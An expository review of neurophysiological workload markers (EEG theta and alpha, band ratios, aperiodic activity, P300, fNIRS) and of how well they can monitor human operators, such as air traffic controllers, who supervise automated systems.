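# Neurophysiological markers of mental workload and their use in monitoring people who supervise automation and AI

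## What mental workload is and how it is measured

Mental workload is the degree to which a person's limited mental resources are in use during a task. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tried to measure it since the 1950s, and air traffic control was one of the first settings they studied. They have mostly asked people how hard they were working or scored how well they did. They also use markers, which are measurable features of a brain or body signal that change with workload. Examples are the strength of certain rhythms in the electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) and the variation in time between heartbeats. A sensor can follow a marker from moment to moment without interrupting the person. This is much of the appeal of using markers to monitor people who supervise automated systems,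 since they may go a long time without doing anything an observer could score.

The operator is the person who does the task or supervises the machine that does it. In *Cardiovascular Biomarkers' Inherent Timescales in Mental Workload Assessment*, researchers in Germany had air traffic controllers sequence airport arrivals in a simulator at 25, 35, 45 or 55 aircraft an hour. Some runs included a priority request for a flight with a sick passenger. The traffic level and the priority request set the task demand, which is what the task requires regardless of who the operator is.

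Workload also depends on the person doing the task. Bernhardt, Jorgenson and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking Workload and Engagement in Air Traffic Control Students*, recorded EEG from 47 students during one approach-control scenario. The 20 less experienced students showed slightly higher workload than the other 27, but the difference was only a trend. It probably arises because practice makes parts of a task automatic. *Mental workload and driving* gives the same explanation for why the same traffic can load a novice driver more than an experienced one. Fatigue, in contrast, increases workload. A skilled controller handling the same 45 aircraft at the end of a long shift processes information more slowly, so the task takes up more of their remaining capacity.

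### One pool of resources, or several

In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a single pool of mental effort from which all tasks draw. On a strict reading, any two demanding tasks should get in each other's way, and making one harder should hurt the other. Sometimes it doesn't. Christopher Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), recounts how he went through more than 50 studies of people doing two things at once. He looked at whether the tasks used the same mental structures, and whether a harder version of one left the other untouched. Out of this came multiple resource theory, which splits the pool along four lines:

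- Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Spatial material uses different resources from verbal material.
- Within perception, seeing uses different resources from hearing.
- Within seeing, focal vision (reading, recognising symbols) uses different resources from ambient vision (sensing movement and orientation across the whole visual field).

The more mental resources two tasks share, the harder they are to do together. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives the example of an air traffic controller, who can easily talk to a pilot while scanning the radar but cannot easily talk while listening to another controller. Talking and listening both need the resources for language, whereas scanning is mostly spatial and visual.

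Wickens also gives a simple formula for scoring the conflict between two tasks. Each task scores 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and the pair gets another point for each of the four dimensions on which the tasks overlap. Two easy tasks therefore score 2 if they have no overlap and 5 if they overlap on three dimensions. Wickens and a colleague tested a slightly modified version on data from a driving simulator, with three levels of road difficulty and three ways of presenting a second task. It accounted for 98 percent of the variance in how well drivers responded to hazards and 92 percent in how well they did the second task. These figures describe differences between the nine conditions, which are easier to predict than an individual driver's behaviour at a particular time. The formula predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected their steering at the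 expense of everything else.

Designers can use the model to rank designs, but not to judge whether a given score is acceptable. Wickens lists the lack of a single scale for marking the point of overload as one of the theory's open problems. He also distinguishes the theory from the concept of workload. The theory matters most when several tasks together exceed a person's capacity, and adds little when there is capacity to spare. He notes that physiological measures work in both cases but generally do not show which resource is in use.

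### Demand, effort, stress and fatigue

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of mental workload. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected 68 definitions from the literature before proposing their own, which centres on how far a task activates a finite pool of resources. They complain that many researchers write "mental workload" when they mean the difficulty of the task as set beforehand. This confusion causes problems when someone trains a computer model to recognise "high workload" from examples in which only the task's demand was known to be high.

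Effort is what the operator puts into a task. It usually rises with demand, but an operator who cares little about succeeding may put little effort into a demanding task.

The international ergonomics standard ISO 10075-1 uses "mental stress" in an unusual sense, to mean all the outside influences that act on a person's mind. It calls their immediate effect on that person "mental strain" (Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues, 2026, *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*). In ordinary speech, stress is the response, a state of tension under threat or pressure. A person waiting for a biopsy result, for example, is under stress even with no task to do. This complicates measurement, since a racing heart may come from mental workload or from stress in the ordinary sense.

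Workload can change within seconds when a pilot calls in an emergency, but fatigue builds up over a shift and remains after the traffic thins out. *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection* treats fatigue in controllers as a state of reduced readiness that results from prolonged mental load, constant watching and continuous decisions.

### Overload, underload and steady performance

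Wickens divides the range of demand into two regions. In the lower region, the operator has spare capacity to handle surprises. In the upper region, overload, demand exceeds capacity and performance breaks down. Some researchers call the boundary between them the "red line".

Underload, in which demands are too low to sustain attention, is also a hazard. Rey-Becerra and colleagues interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy supplier, who described long spells of passive monitoring with falling attention, and then a network failure that brought several tasks and too much information at once. The dispatchers found the sudden change itself especially exhausting. The National Research Council describes a Canadian review of 217 air traffic control incidents in which most of the operational errors happened when traffic complexity was low. This count doesn't establish how risky quiet periods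 are, because controllers may spend more of their hours in them, but it does suggest that errors don't come mainly from having too much to do. Workload can also be high when demand is low, because watching a quiet screen can be hard mental work.

Performance is a poor guide to where an operator stands between these extremes. As traffic builds up, a controller can keep aircraft safely apart by putting in more effort, so performance stays steady while workload climbs and spare capacity shrinks. Controllers also change how they work. In 1971, Jean-Claude Sperandio showed that they responded to an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. They can also drop minor tasks, put aircraft into holding patterns, or ask a colleague to take something over. Further traffic should produce errors only when these options run out, and the errors may come late. In the study by Bernhardt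 and colleagues, both groups of students made the most mistakes after the busiest period had passed.

### Three classes of measure

Self-report is the cheapest class of measure. Operators give a single rating, work through a short series of yes-or-no decisions that ends in a number, or rate several aspects of the task separately. They usually do so afterwards, so a rating depends on memory and combines everything that happened during the task. Two people may also rate the same workload differently, one at 60 and the other at 40. Even so, some safety rules already rely on the operator's own judgement. *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning* cites a European regulation that requires controllers to halt operations when they cannot be sure of performing their tasks.

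Performance measures come in two kinds. Scores on the primary task, the job itself, show directly whether the work is getting done, but for the reasons above they can stay the same when workload rises. Researchers therefore add a secondary task, such as responding to tones, and use performance on it to estimate spare capacity. If responses to the tones slow down, the main job is presumably taking up more of the operator's resources. However, the secondary task can disturb the main one, and according to Longo and colleagues it detects only large changes in workload.

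Physiological signals are continuous and require no response from the operator, so they are an obvious choice for measuring workload when there is little behaviour to score. However, they also change for reasons unrelated to workload. Heart rate rises when a person climbs stairs, for example, and pupils widen when the lights are dimmed. The raw signals also need cleaning to remove muscle activity and outside interference, often after the session.

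Researchers judge these measures by a common set of criteria. Sensitivity is how well a measure responds to changes in workload, such as whether it can distinguish 35 aircraft an hour from 45. Diagnosticity is how well it identifies the source of a change, such as the radio rather than the radar. Reliability is whether it gives similar results when the same conditions recur. Validity is whether it captures workload at all, and researchers usually check whether its results agree with other workload measures or help to explain performance. Intrusiveness is how much measuring interferes with the work. No measure does well on every criterion, and Longo and colleagues found that only a small proportion of studies checked how their measures performed. Most researchers assumed that a measure someone had once shown to be valid would also be valid in their own study.

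### The n-back task, MATB and NASA-TLX

Three tools recur throughout this research. Two are tasks for creating workload and one is a questionnaire for rating it.

In the n-back task, a person hears or sees a series of items and must remember the one that came n places earlier. In a spoken 2-back version with the digits 3, 8, 5, 1, the person says "3" on hearing 5 and "8" on hearing 1. In another common version, they press a button when the current item matches the one n places back. Raising n increases the load on memory while the sounds and responses stay much the same, so a change in the EEG is harder to attribute to extra sound or movement. However, hardly any real jobs resemble this task.

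The Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), which NASA developed in the early 1990s, comes closer to one. It is a simplified flight simulator that people who are not pilots can use. The participant does up to four things at once:

- respond to warning lights and drifting scales, scored on speed, accuracy and false alarms;
- hold a moving target at the centre of a window with a joystick, scored on average distance from the centre;
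- answer radio messages addressed to their own call sign and ignore the rest;
- switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at 2,500 units each.

Experimenters raise the demand of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) by adding sub-tasks or making events more frequent. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies that compared low and high load. The median was 3 events a minute for low load and 23.5 for high. But "low" went up to 17.2 events a minute and "high" started at 9, so one laboratory's low load was busier than another's high load. Only seven studies described their settings in enough detail for others to repeat them. The median test lasted 20 minutes, while *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reports that controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours. MATB is therefore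 better suited to studying overload than the slow effects of having little to do.

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the most widely used workload questionnaire. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), started from ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments. The final version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Each runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and on the performance scale a high number means the person felt they did badly. The person then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is

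workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

If a controller gives ratings of 80, 10, 70, 30, 60 and 50, in the order above, with weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1, the weighted ratings add up to 970. Dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a score of about 65. The unweighted average of the six ratings would be 50.

Many researchers use the plain average, known as "raw" TLX. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that weighting takes time and that the raw and weighted scores correlate highly in some studies. High correlation is enough for ranking conditions, but the example shows that the two values are not interchangeable.

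The questionnaire responds to demand. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed it and judged it reliably sensitive to the changes experimenters make. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors* reported that controllers' scores rose when simulated traffic was heavy, as did the ratings they gave during the task. However, the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an expert check of the original publication, found that the publication tested validity but did not measure reliability or test whether the six scales measure a single construct. Because frustration and physical demand count toward the total, a high score can partly reflect annoyance or physical effort.

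### What automation leaves to the operator

Most of these tools were developed for people who were actively performing tasks. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a different kind of job. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with whatever remains, which is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Monitoring an automatic system leaves an operator less prepared to take over from it. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be clumsy at the controls when manual control is needed. The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over from a failing automatic system has to act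 at once on very little information. Correcting their own clumsy control movements then adds to their workload.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge calls it "very boring but very responsible" work, and cites laboratory evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The job also requires skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

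Bainbridge argues that if a computer has the job of making decisions because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is difficult if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place. She cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

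## EEG markers of workload

Researchers process a raw EEG recording in several steps to get a measure of workload, and a different choice at any step can change the result. Most EEG markers of workload are band powers, meaning the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies. The main ranges are theta (about 4 to 8 Hz, or cycles per second), alpha (about 8 to 13 Hz) and beta (about 13 to 30 Hz). Event-related potentials, which are average responses to events such as tones, need a different method.

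### From scalp voltage to band power

An electrode on the scalp picks up the combined electrical activity of a huge number of brain cells. One cell contributes too little to detect, so the signal mostly reflects cells that are active in step with each other. The signal is still only some tens of microvolts. The amplifier records the voltage at each electrode relative to a reference electrode. Electrode names begin with a letter for the region: F for frontal, C for central, P for parietal (the upper back of the head) and O for occipital (the lower back, over the visual areas). A "z" marks the midline, so Fz is on the frontal midline and Pz is on the parietal midline.

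Radüntz (2017) describes a fairly typical processing chain in *Dual Frequency Head Maps*. She recorded EEG from 54 working adults with 25 electrodes, sampling 500 times a second, while they did nine tasks of varying difficulty. She then filtered out frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 40 Hz to remove slow drifts, such as those from sweat, and interference from mains electricity, which is at 50 Hz in Europe.

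Filtering cannot take out eye and muscle activity, because their frequencies overlap with those of the brain. A blink produces a slow wave much larger than the EEG, and it is strongest at the front of the head, which is where researchers look for theta. Tension in the jaw and neck adds fast activity that overlaps with beta. The usual remedy is independent component analysis, which treats the recording as a mixture:

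recorded voltages = mixing weights × underlying sources.

An algorithm estimates the weights by making the sources as statistically independent of each other as possible. A person or, in Radüntz's case, a program then picks out the sources that appear to be blinks or muscle activity, sets them to zero, and recombines the rest. A blink left in the data is counted as theta, while removing a source that combines blinks with brain activity also removes real theta.

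Radüntz next subtracted the average signal across all electrodes from each electrode's signal and cut the recording into 10-second segments that overlapped by 5 seconds, which gave a new reading every 5 seconds. A segment lasting T seconds can only separate frequencies at least 1/T Hz apart, so a 1-second segment gives points 1 Hz apart, very few of which fall within the theta band. Longer segments give steadier estimates but blur sudden changes.

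The Fourier transform then expresses each segment as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. The squared size of each wave is the power at that frequency. Many laboratories split the segment into shorter overlapping pieces and average their spectra (Welch's method), which reduces random variation but makes the frequency steps coarser. Band power is the average across the band:

theta power = sum of the power at each frequency step from 4 to 8 Hz ÷ number of steps.

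Fixed band limits don't suit everyone. If a person's alpha rhythm peaks at 8 Hz, part of it falls within the theta band. Some researchers therefore locate each participant's alpha peak first, as in *Amputees but not healthy subjects optimally integrate non-spatially matched visuo-tactile stimuli*, an experiment on vision and touch that used EEG to estimate workload.

The last step is to compare the reading with a baseline, because raw band power differs a great deal between people for reasons unrelated to workload, such as skull thickness. If alpha power falls from 8 at baseline to 5 during a task, the change is −37.5 percent, or about −2 decibels (10 × log₁₀(5/8)). Radüntz instead used z-scores, which subtract the person's mean and divide by their standard deviation. With a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, an alpha power of 5 gives a z-score of −1. She took the means and standard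 deviations from the first minute of every task, so that they covered a range of difficulty before fatigue set in. A control room would need a similar calibration for every operator, and one made at the start of a shift might no longer fit by the end.

### Why theta tends to rise and alpha to fall

In Radüntz's data, frontal theta power rose and parietal alpha power fell as the tasks got harder. Most researchers expect this pattern, but the two changes probably have different causes.

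The theta that rises with load is strongest over the middle of the frontal cortex. In *Aperiodic and oscillatory systems underpinning human domain-general cognition*, Lu, Dermody and colleagues (2024) traced it to medial frontal regions that include the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers associate with handling conflicts and errors. According to the review *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, nobody is certain what the rhythm does, but it seems to reflect a need for cognitive control, which means deliberately directing attention when habit isn't enough. Hard tasks create this need. Surprising events also produce brief theta responses, and theta rises with fatigue and sleepiness.

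Alpha is strongest when a person relaxes with their eyes closed and large groups of neurons at the back of the brain are active in step. When those neurons start to process what the person sees, they fall out of step and alpha power drops. A common account is that alpha helps suppress brain regions the current task doesn't need. If this is right, alpha should fall when a task requires more visual processing and rise when a person has to shut out what they see to think.

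Experiments have found both increases and decreases in alpha power under higher load. *EEG, Pupil Dilations, and Other Physiological Measures of Working Memory Load* (2024) reports an experiment in which people memorised sets of letters and then judged a test letter. While they held the letters in mind, alpha power rose with the number of letters, including at the back of the head. Lu and colleagues also found that alpha rose with demand in occipital regions, and suggest that the brain was inhibiting early visual areas. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high load lowered alpha and left theta unchanged while people memorised material, but raised theta and left alpha unchanged when they had to recognise it.

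This could be a problem for monitoring. A controller's alpha should fall while they search a crowded radar screen, but it may rise again when they pause to work out a landing sequence in their head, even if their workload is just as high. This may have happened in Radüntz's experiment. Her index, which combined frontal theta with parietal alpha, placed the Stroop task (naming the colour of the lettering while ignoring the colour word it spells) above memory tasks such as the 2-back, although participants rated the memory tasks as harder and made more mistakes on them. Radüntz attributes the lower ratings for the Stroop task to its playful character. Another possible explanation for the result is that holding letters in mind kept alpha high during the memory tasks.

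Beta is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues found that frontal beta rose with demand, and they link it to control over behaviour. But muscle tension can also increase beta, and people often tense up when they concentrate.

### How large the changes are

The best estimates come from Chikhi and colleagues (2022), in *EEG measures of cognitive workload*, who pooled 45 effect sizes from 24 studies with 723 participants. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between higher and lower workload in standard deviations:

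- theta: g = 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.95
- beta: g = 0.50, from 0.21 to 0.79
- alpha: g = −0.25, from −0.45 to −0.04

The abstract gives the last limit as 0.04, without the minus sign. This is probably a misprint, since a positive limit would make the interval include zero, and the authors describe the effect as significant.

If readings in both conditions follow a bell curve, a g of 0.68 means that a theta reading picked at random from the high-load condition will exceed one from the low-load condition about 68 percent of the time. For alpha, the high-load reading will be lower about 57 percent of the time, which is not much better than chance. Chikhi and colleagues conclude that theta, particularly frontal theta, is the best single index. They also found that results varied between studies and saw signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller.

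*A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (2019) found that 75 percent of the studies that examined theta reported a significant effect, compared with 59 percent for alpha and 58 percent for beta. These percentages are a crude comparison because they don't account for effect size or the number of participants.

The changes can be much smaller when people do several things at once, as most operators do. In *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates* (2025), high load during multitasking raised theta by only 0.20 standard deviations and beta by 0.19. Alpha rose at three electrodes under high load, although it usually falls.

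A more recent meta-analysis, *Mapping the Digital Mind* (2026), reports a far larger effect for alpha, a drop of 0.70 standard deviations across 18 studies with 750 participants. But this is the drop when people engage in a task at all, which is a bigger change than going from an easy task to a hard one. There may also be an error in the calculation, because the results vary less between studies than those of real experiments almost ever do. If the 18 studies differed only by chance, the usual statistic for the spread between them (Cochran's Q) would be around 17, but the meta-analysis reports 1.01.

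Although theta leads in the averages, alpha and beta can be more reliable across tasks. *Continuous decoding of cognitive load from electroencephalography* describes computer models trained to distinguish high from low load in one task and then tested on another. Models that used only alpha or only beta did this reliably, while those that used theta or the slower delta band did considerably worse. Frontal theta may therefore respond strongly to load but in a way that differs from task to task.

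### The theta/alpha ratio and the engagement index

If theta rises with load and alpha falls, dividing one by the other should give a larger change than either alone. The theta/alpha ratio, also called the task load index, is

theta/alpha ratio = frontal theta power ÷ parietal alpha power,

usually with theta from Fz and alpha from Pz. Suppose that theta goes from 4 to 6 and alpha from 8 to 5 as traffic builds up. The ratio then goes from 4/8 = 0.5 to 6/5 = 1.2. Theta has grown by half and alpha has shrunk by three-eighths, but the ratio has more than doubled.

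The engagement index is meant to show how far a person is attending to the task:

engagement index = beta ÷ (alpha + theta),

with power pooled over Cz, P3, Pz and P4. With beta at 3, alpha at 8 and theta at 4, it is 3/12 = 0.25. If the person's attention wanes and the slower rhythms strengthen, to 11 for alpha and 5 for theta, it falls to 3/16, or about 0.19.

A rise in theta increases the theta/alpha ratio but lowers the engagement index, so either index can change substantially while the other barely changes. For simplicity, these examples assume that the band powers are the same at all the electrodes. The busy controller in the first example, with theta at 6, alpha at 5 and beta still at 3, has an engagement index of 3/11, or about 0.27. This is barely above the starting value of 0.25 because the increase in theta has cancelled out most of the effect of the fall in alpha. The inattentive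 person in the second example has a theta/alpha ratio of 5/11, or about 0.45, which is close to the original 0.5.

A change in a ratio also doesn't show which part of it changed. A theta/alpha ratio of 1.2 could come from theta of 6 and alpha of 5, or from theta of 9.6 and alpha of 8. The cause of the change may also be something other than workload. Holm, Lukander and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Brain Load from the EEG*, proposed the Fz/Pz ratio as a two-electrode index for a small wearable device and called it "brainbeat". It rose with both the number of tasks people had to do at once and the time they had been awake. A high reading near the end of a night shift could therefore come from heavy traffic, tiredness or both.

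Researchers have also proposed brain rate, which averages frequencies across the whole spectrum, and microstates, which are brief stable patterns of voltage across the scalp.

### Raufi and Longo's test of band ratios

Raufi and Longo (2022), in *An Evaluation of the EEG alpha-to-theta and theta-to-alpha band Ratios*, tested whether these ratios distinguish high from low workload better than theta or alpha alone. They used an existing dataset of 48 people who wore a 14-channel headset during 2.5 minutes of rest and 2.5 minutes of a multitasking test. After each period, participants rated their mental effort from 1 to 9. Raufi and Longo treated ratings of 1 to 4 as low workload and 6 to 9 as high, and discarded the 5s. They labeled workload by rating rather than by condition because workload can differ from task demand, for example when a resting person's mind wanders.

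Because the headset has no electrodes at Fz or Pz, Raufi and Longo averaged theta over groups of two, four or six frontal electrodes, and alpha over two parietal electrodes, one on each side. For each second of a recording, they calculated the three theta values, the alpha value, the three theta/alpha ratios and their inverses (alpha/theta), which gave ten series of 150 values per recording.

They did not feed these numbers directly to a model. Software calculated 210 statistical features, such as the median, the slope and the variability, and the researchers kept the seven or so that best separated the two classes. They then trained three common kinds of classifier:

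- logistic regression, which weights the features and adds them up into a probability;
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes;
- a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no thresholds.

The researchers trained each model on a random 70 percent of the participants, tested it on the other 30 percent, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The three kinds of classifier did about equally well.

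On the real data, accuracy was modest. Raufi and Longo report 50 to 60 percent for theta or alpha alone and 47.7 to 71.0 percent for the ratios. If the classes were of similar size, guessing would be right about half the time. The six ratios average about 58 percent and the four single-band measures about 56 percent, and this small advantage comes mostly from a single score of 71 percent.

There is reason to doubt that score, which came from the theta/alpha ratio with four frontal electrodes. The reciprocal of that ratio, alpha/theta, scored 47.7 percent, although it contains exactly the same information. Inverting a series does change features such as its mean and variability, which could account for some of the 23-point gap. But a gap this large looks more like the instability to be expected from 48 people than a real difference in brain activity.

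Raufi and Longo thought their sample was too small, so they used a program to generate 180 synthetic participants with data resembling the real data, and repeated the analysis on all 228. The best accuracy rose from 71.0 to 84.5 percent, for an alpha/theta ratio that had scored 53.3 percent on real people. The measure that had previously scored best fell to 60.8 percent. But the test sets now included synthetic participants, which the program had generated from the same 48 people whose data the models were learning from. The 84.5 percent therefore largely reflects how well the models classified the program's output. Raufi and Longo conclude that ratios can discriminate levels of self-reported workload, but the scores on real people support this only weakly. They could not determine whether using more electrodes helps.

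A model that separates rest from task may be detecting differences other than workload, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this. A person taking a multitasking test watches a changing display, moves their eyes and hands, and probably tenses some muscles, while a resting person does little of this. Eye movements are a particular worry because several frontal electrodes sit close to the eyes. The preprint's count for each participant shows that the cleaning step removed no components from 27 of the 48 rest recordings and 29 of the 48 task recordings, although the text gives an average of about one and a half components removed. If the count is right, many blinks probably stayed in the data.

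The contrast also covers only the two ends of the workload scale. A control-room supervisor already knows that the operators are working, and needs to know whether their load is ordinary or too high, which is much harder to detect. In *Measurement Criteria for Neurophysiological Monitoring and Neuroadaptive Interfaces*, Schroeder (2025) recorded 80 people at three levels of load on the n-back task and MATB. Models separated the extreme levels with 80 to 90 percent accuracy, but neighbouring levels, such as 0-back and 1-back, with only around 60 percent. A light seven-channel headset did about as well as a 64-channel laboratory system.

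### Rhythms and the aperiodic background

Band power, whether in single bands or ratios, also combines rhythmic activity with aperiodic activity, which has no regular cycle and contributes power at every frequency. In an EEG spectrum, aperiodic activity forms a smooth curve that slopes down from low to high frequencies, and rhythms appear as bumps on that curve. Theta power as laboratories usually calculate it includes the aperiodic power between 4 and 8 Hz, even if the person has no theta rhythm.

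Donoghue, Dominguez and Voytek (2020), in *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity*, describe the spectrum with a simple model:

log₁₀ power at frequency f = b − χ × log₁₀ f + peaks.

Here b (the offset) sets the height of the background, χ (the exponent) sets how steeply it falls, and each peak is a bell-shaped bump representing one rhythm. If there are no peaks, power at 6 Hz divided by power at 10 Hz is (10/6)^χ, which is 1.67 when χ is 1 and 2.15 when χ is 1.5. Raising χ from 1 to 1.5 therefore increases the theta/alpha ratio by 29 percent, even though the signal contains no theta or alpha rhythm.

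Donoghue and colleagues analysed recordings from 111 children and adults resting with their eyes closed. The theta/beta ratio, which some researchers use as a marker of attention, correlated more strongly with the aperiodic exponent (0.77) than with the theta rhythm (0.34) or the beta rhythm (−0.28). The theta/alpha ratio mostly reflected alpha, with a correlation of −0.89, and correlated only weakly with the exponent (0.26). Alpha is strongest when the eyes are closed, so it may dominate this ratio less in someone watching a screen.

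Donoghue and colleagues also took both bands from the same electrodes, whereas the workload ratio divides theta at the front of the head by alpha further back. This makes the workload ratio more vulnerable to changes in the offset, which raise or lower all frequencies at an electrode equally and so cancel out only when both bands come from that electrode. *Task-related changes in aperiodic activity are related to visual working memory capacity* (2025) found that the offset fell at the back of the head while people held items in memory, and that the exponent rose towards the front. A lower offset at the back would by itself reduce measured alpha power and raise the workload ratio.

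In the same experiment, aperiodic activity changed when people went from a baseline period to the memory task, but the change did not depend on how many items they had to remember. A classifier that relied on this change could therefore distinguish rest from task well, as in Raufi and Longo's test, but fail to distinguish levels of load.

Theta and alpha findings can still reflect real rhythms. Rawls and Sponheim (2025), in *Oscillatory and Aperiodic Contributions to EEG Event‐Related Time‐Frequency Metrics During Cognitive Control*, separated rhythms from background activity in 64 people who judged the direction of an arrow among distracting arrows and 44 people who played a gambling game. The study was a registered report, so they fixed most of the analysis before looking at the data. The rise in mid-frontal theta and the fall in parietal alpha after each event came mainly from real rhythms.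 But the background also changed within a second of the event, and subtracting a pre-event baseline did not remove this change, although many researchers assume that it does.

The aperiodic background may itself be a useful marker of workload. Lu and colleagues compared hard and easy conditions in three tasks. Participants remembered four items or two, switched between rules or repeated one, and found the odd item out with or without misleading cues. Each task had one version with letters or digits and another with colours. After separating the aperiodic background from the rhythms, Lu and colleagues found that aperiodic power fell across much of the brain when the task was hard. A classifier trained on this change in one version of a task worked on almost every other version and task, while classifiers that used theta, alpha or beta rhythms often failed to carry over between the memory and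 rule-switching tasks. They also cite an earlier counting experiment in which aperiodic activity tracked load better than the power of the rhythms did.

It's unclear how to reconcile this result with the memory experiment in which the background did not change with the number of items. Lu and colleagues combined EEG with magnetic recordings and looked for patterns across all the sensors together, so they may have detected differences too small to show in an average. It's also uncertain what the background reflects physiologically. A leading idea is that it depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition among brain cells, but the evidence is still indirect.

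Separating the two parts also requires cleaner data than a live monitor may have. The spectrum of a single second of EEG is very noisy, so a curve fitted to it will be unreliable. Rawls and Sponheim averaged many trials before fitting their curves, but an operator's shift has no repeated trials to average. A monitor would need longer stretches of data, which would slow its response.

### Event-related potentials and probe tones

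An event-related potential shows how the brain responds to a particular event. To measure the response to a tone, the experimenter plays it many times, marks each onset in the recording, and cuts out the EEG from just before each tone to about a second after it. Averaging these pieces leaves the response to the tone, because activity with no fixed timing relative to the tone tends to cancel out.

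Workload researchers use the P300 more than any other component. It is a positive peak that usually appears about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus and is largest over the parietal midline. It occurs when a person notices something rare or relevant. In a typical experiment, the participant does a main task while silently counting the occasional high tone in a stream of low ones. Each high tone produces a P300, and its height depends on how much attention the person gives to the tones.

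The P300 evoked by tones played during a task is a measure of spare capacity. If the task becomes harder and takes more of the operator's limited resources, fewer are left for the tones and the P300 shrinks. The tones work like a secondary task, except that the experimenter measures a brain response instead of requiring a button press. The P300 depends mainly on perceiving and evaluating the tone, and little on preparing a movement, so it should shrink more when a radar picture becomes crowded than when a joystick becomes stiff. This gives it some diagnosticity, which theta and alpha mostly lack. Tones compete more directly with listening to a pilot than with looking at a screen, however, so they may underestimate visual load.

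The main practical drawback is that measuring a P300 takes time. A P300 is often smaller than the ongoing EEG around it, and averaging reduces this noise only with the square root of the number of tones. Suppose workload lowers an operator's P300 from 10 microvolts to 7, and the noise around the response to a single tone is 10 microvolts. With 25 tones in each condition, each average has a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 microvolts, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.8, so a real drop of 3 microvolts would be hard to tell from chance. With 100 tones in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 microvolts, and the drop starts to be distinguishable from chance. But if a high tone comes every 10 seconds, 100 of them take almost 17 minutes, and a traffic peak may be over by then.

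Probes also intrude on the work, because counting tones is itself a task and extra sounds in a control room could mask an alarm or a radio call. The recording system must also record each tone's onset to within a few milliseconds. Radüntz chose band power over event-related potentials because it allows continuous monitoring without added stimuli. The 2019 review found that researchers used event-related potentials less often than band power to assess workload.

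Using sounds that the operator can ignore can reduce the intrusion. Schroeder tried auditory probes unrelated to the task, as well as visual ones. Ignored sounds generally produce a weaker P300, so researchers may have to rely on earlier parts of the response or on more repetitions. Events that already belong to the job, such as radio calls, could also serve as probes, but they come at irregular times and differ in content and importance, which makes an average of their responses hard to interpret.

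A small P300 to a tone is ambiguous. It shows that the operator gave the tone little attention, but the operator may have been busy with a demanding main task or not attending to anything in particular. An operator absorbed in an emergency and one who is half asleep can both have a reduced P300.

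## Blood-flow, heart, eye and skin markers

EEG records the brain's electrical activity directly, while the other common markers record changes that follow from it. Active parts of the brain receive more blood. Mental effort also affects the heartbeat, breathing, pupils and sweat glands through the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions a person doesn't have to think about. Like physical exertion, mental effort usually raises activity in the system's sympathetic branch, which prepares the body for action, and lowers activity in its parasympathetic branch, which calms the body.

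### Blood oxygen in the outer brain

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track blood oxygen changes in the outer brain. A headband or cap holds light sources and detectors, usually 2 to 4 cm apart according to *Optical brain imaging and its application to neurofeedback*. The light scatters through the scalp and skull, and some of it reaches a detector after passing through the surface of the brain. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs light differently depending on whether it is carrying any. The device therefore sends in light of two wavelengths and solves one equation for each:

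change in absorption = (a × change in oxygenated haemoglobin + b × change in deoxygenated haemoglobin) × path length.

The constants a and b are known for each wavelength, which leaves the two haemoglobin changes as the unknowns.

When brain cells become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more oxygen than the cells use, so oxygenated haemoglobin rises and deoxygenated haemoglobin falls. Workload researchers mostly look for this change in the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and decision-making and lies behind the forehead, where hair doesn't block the near-infrared light used to measure it. The blood takes several seconds to respond. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* (2026) says that experiments need task blocks of 10 to 30 seconds to get a robust response.

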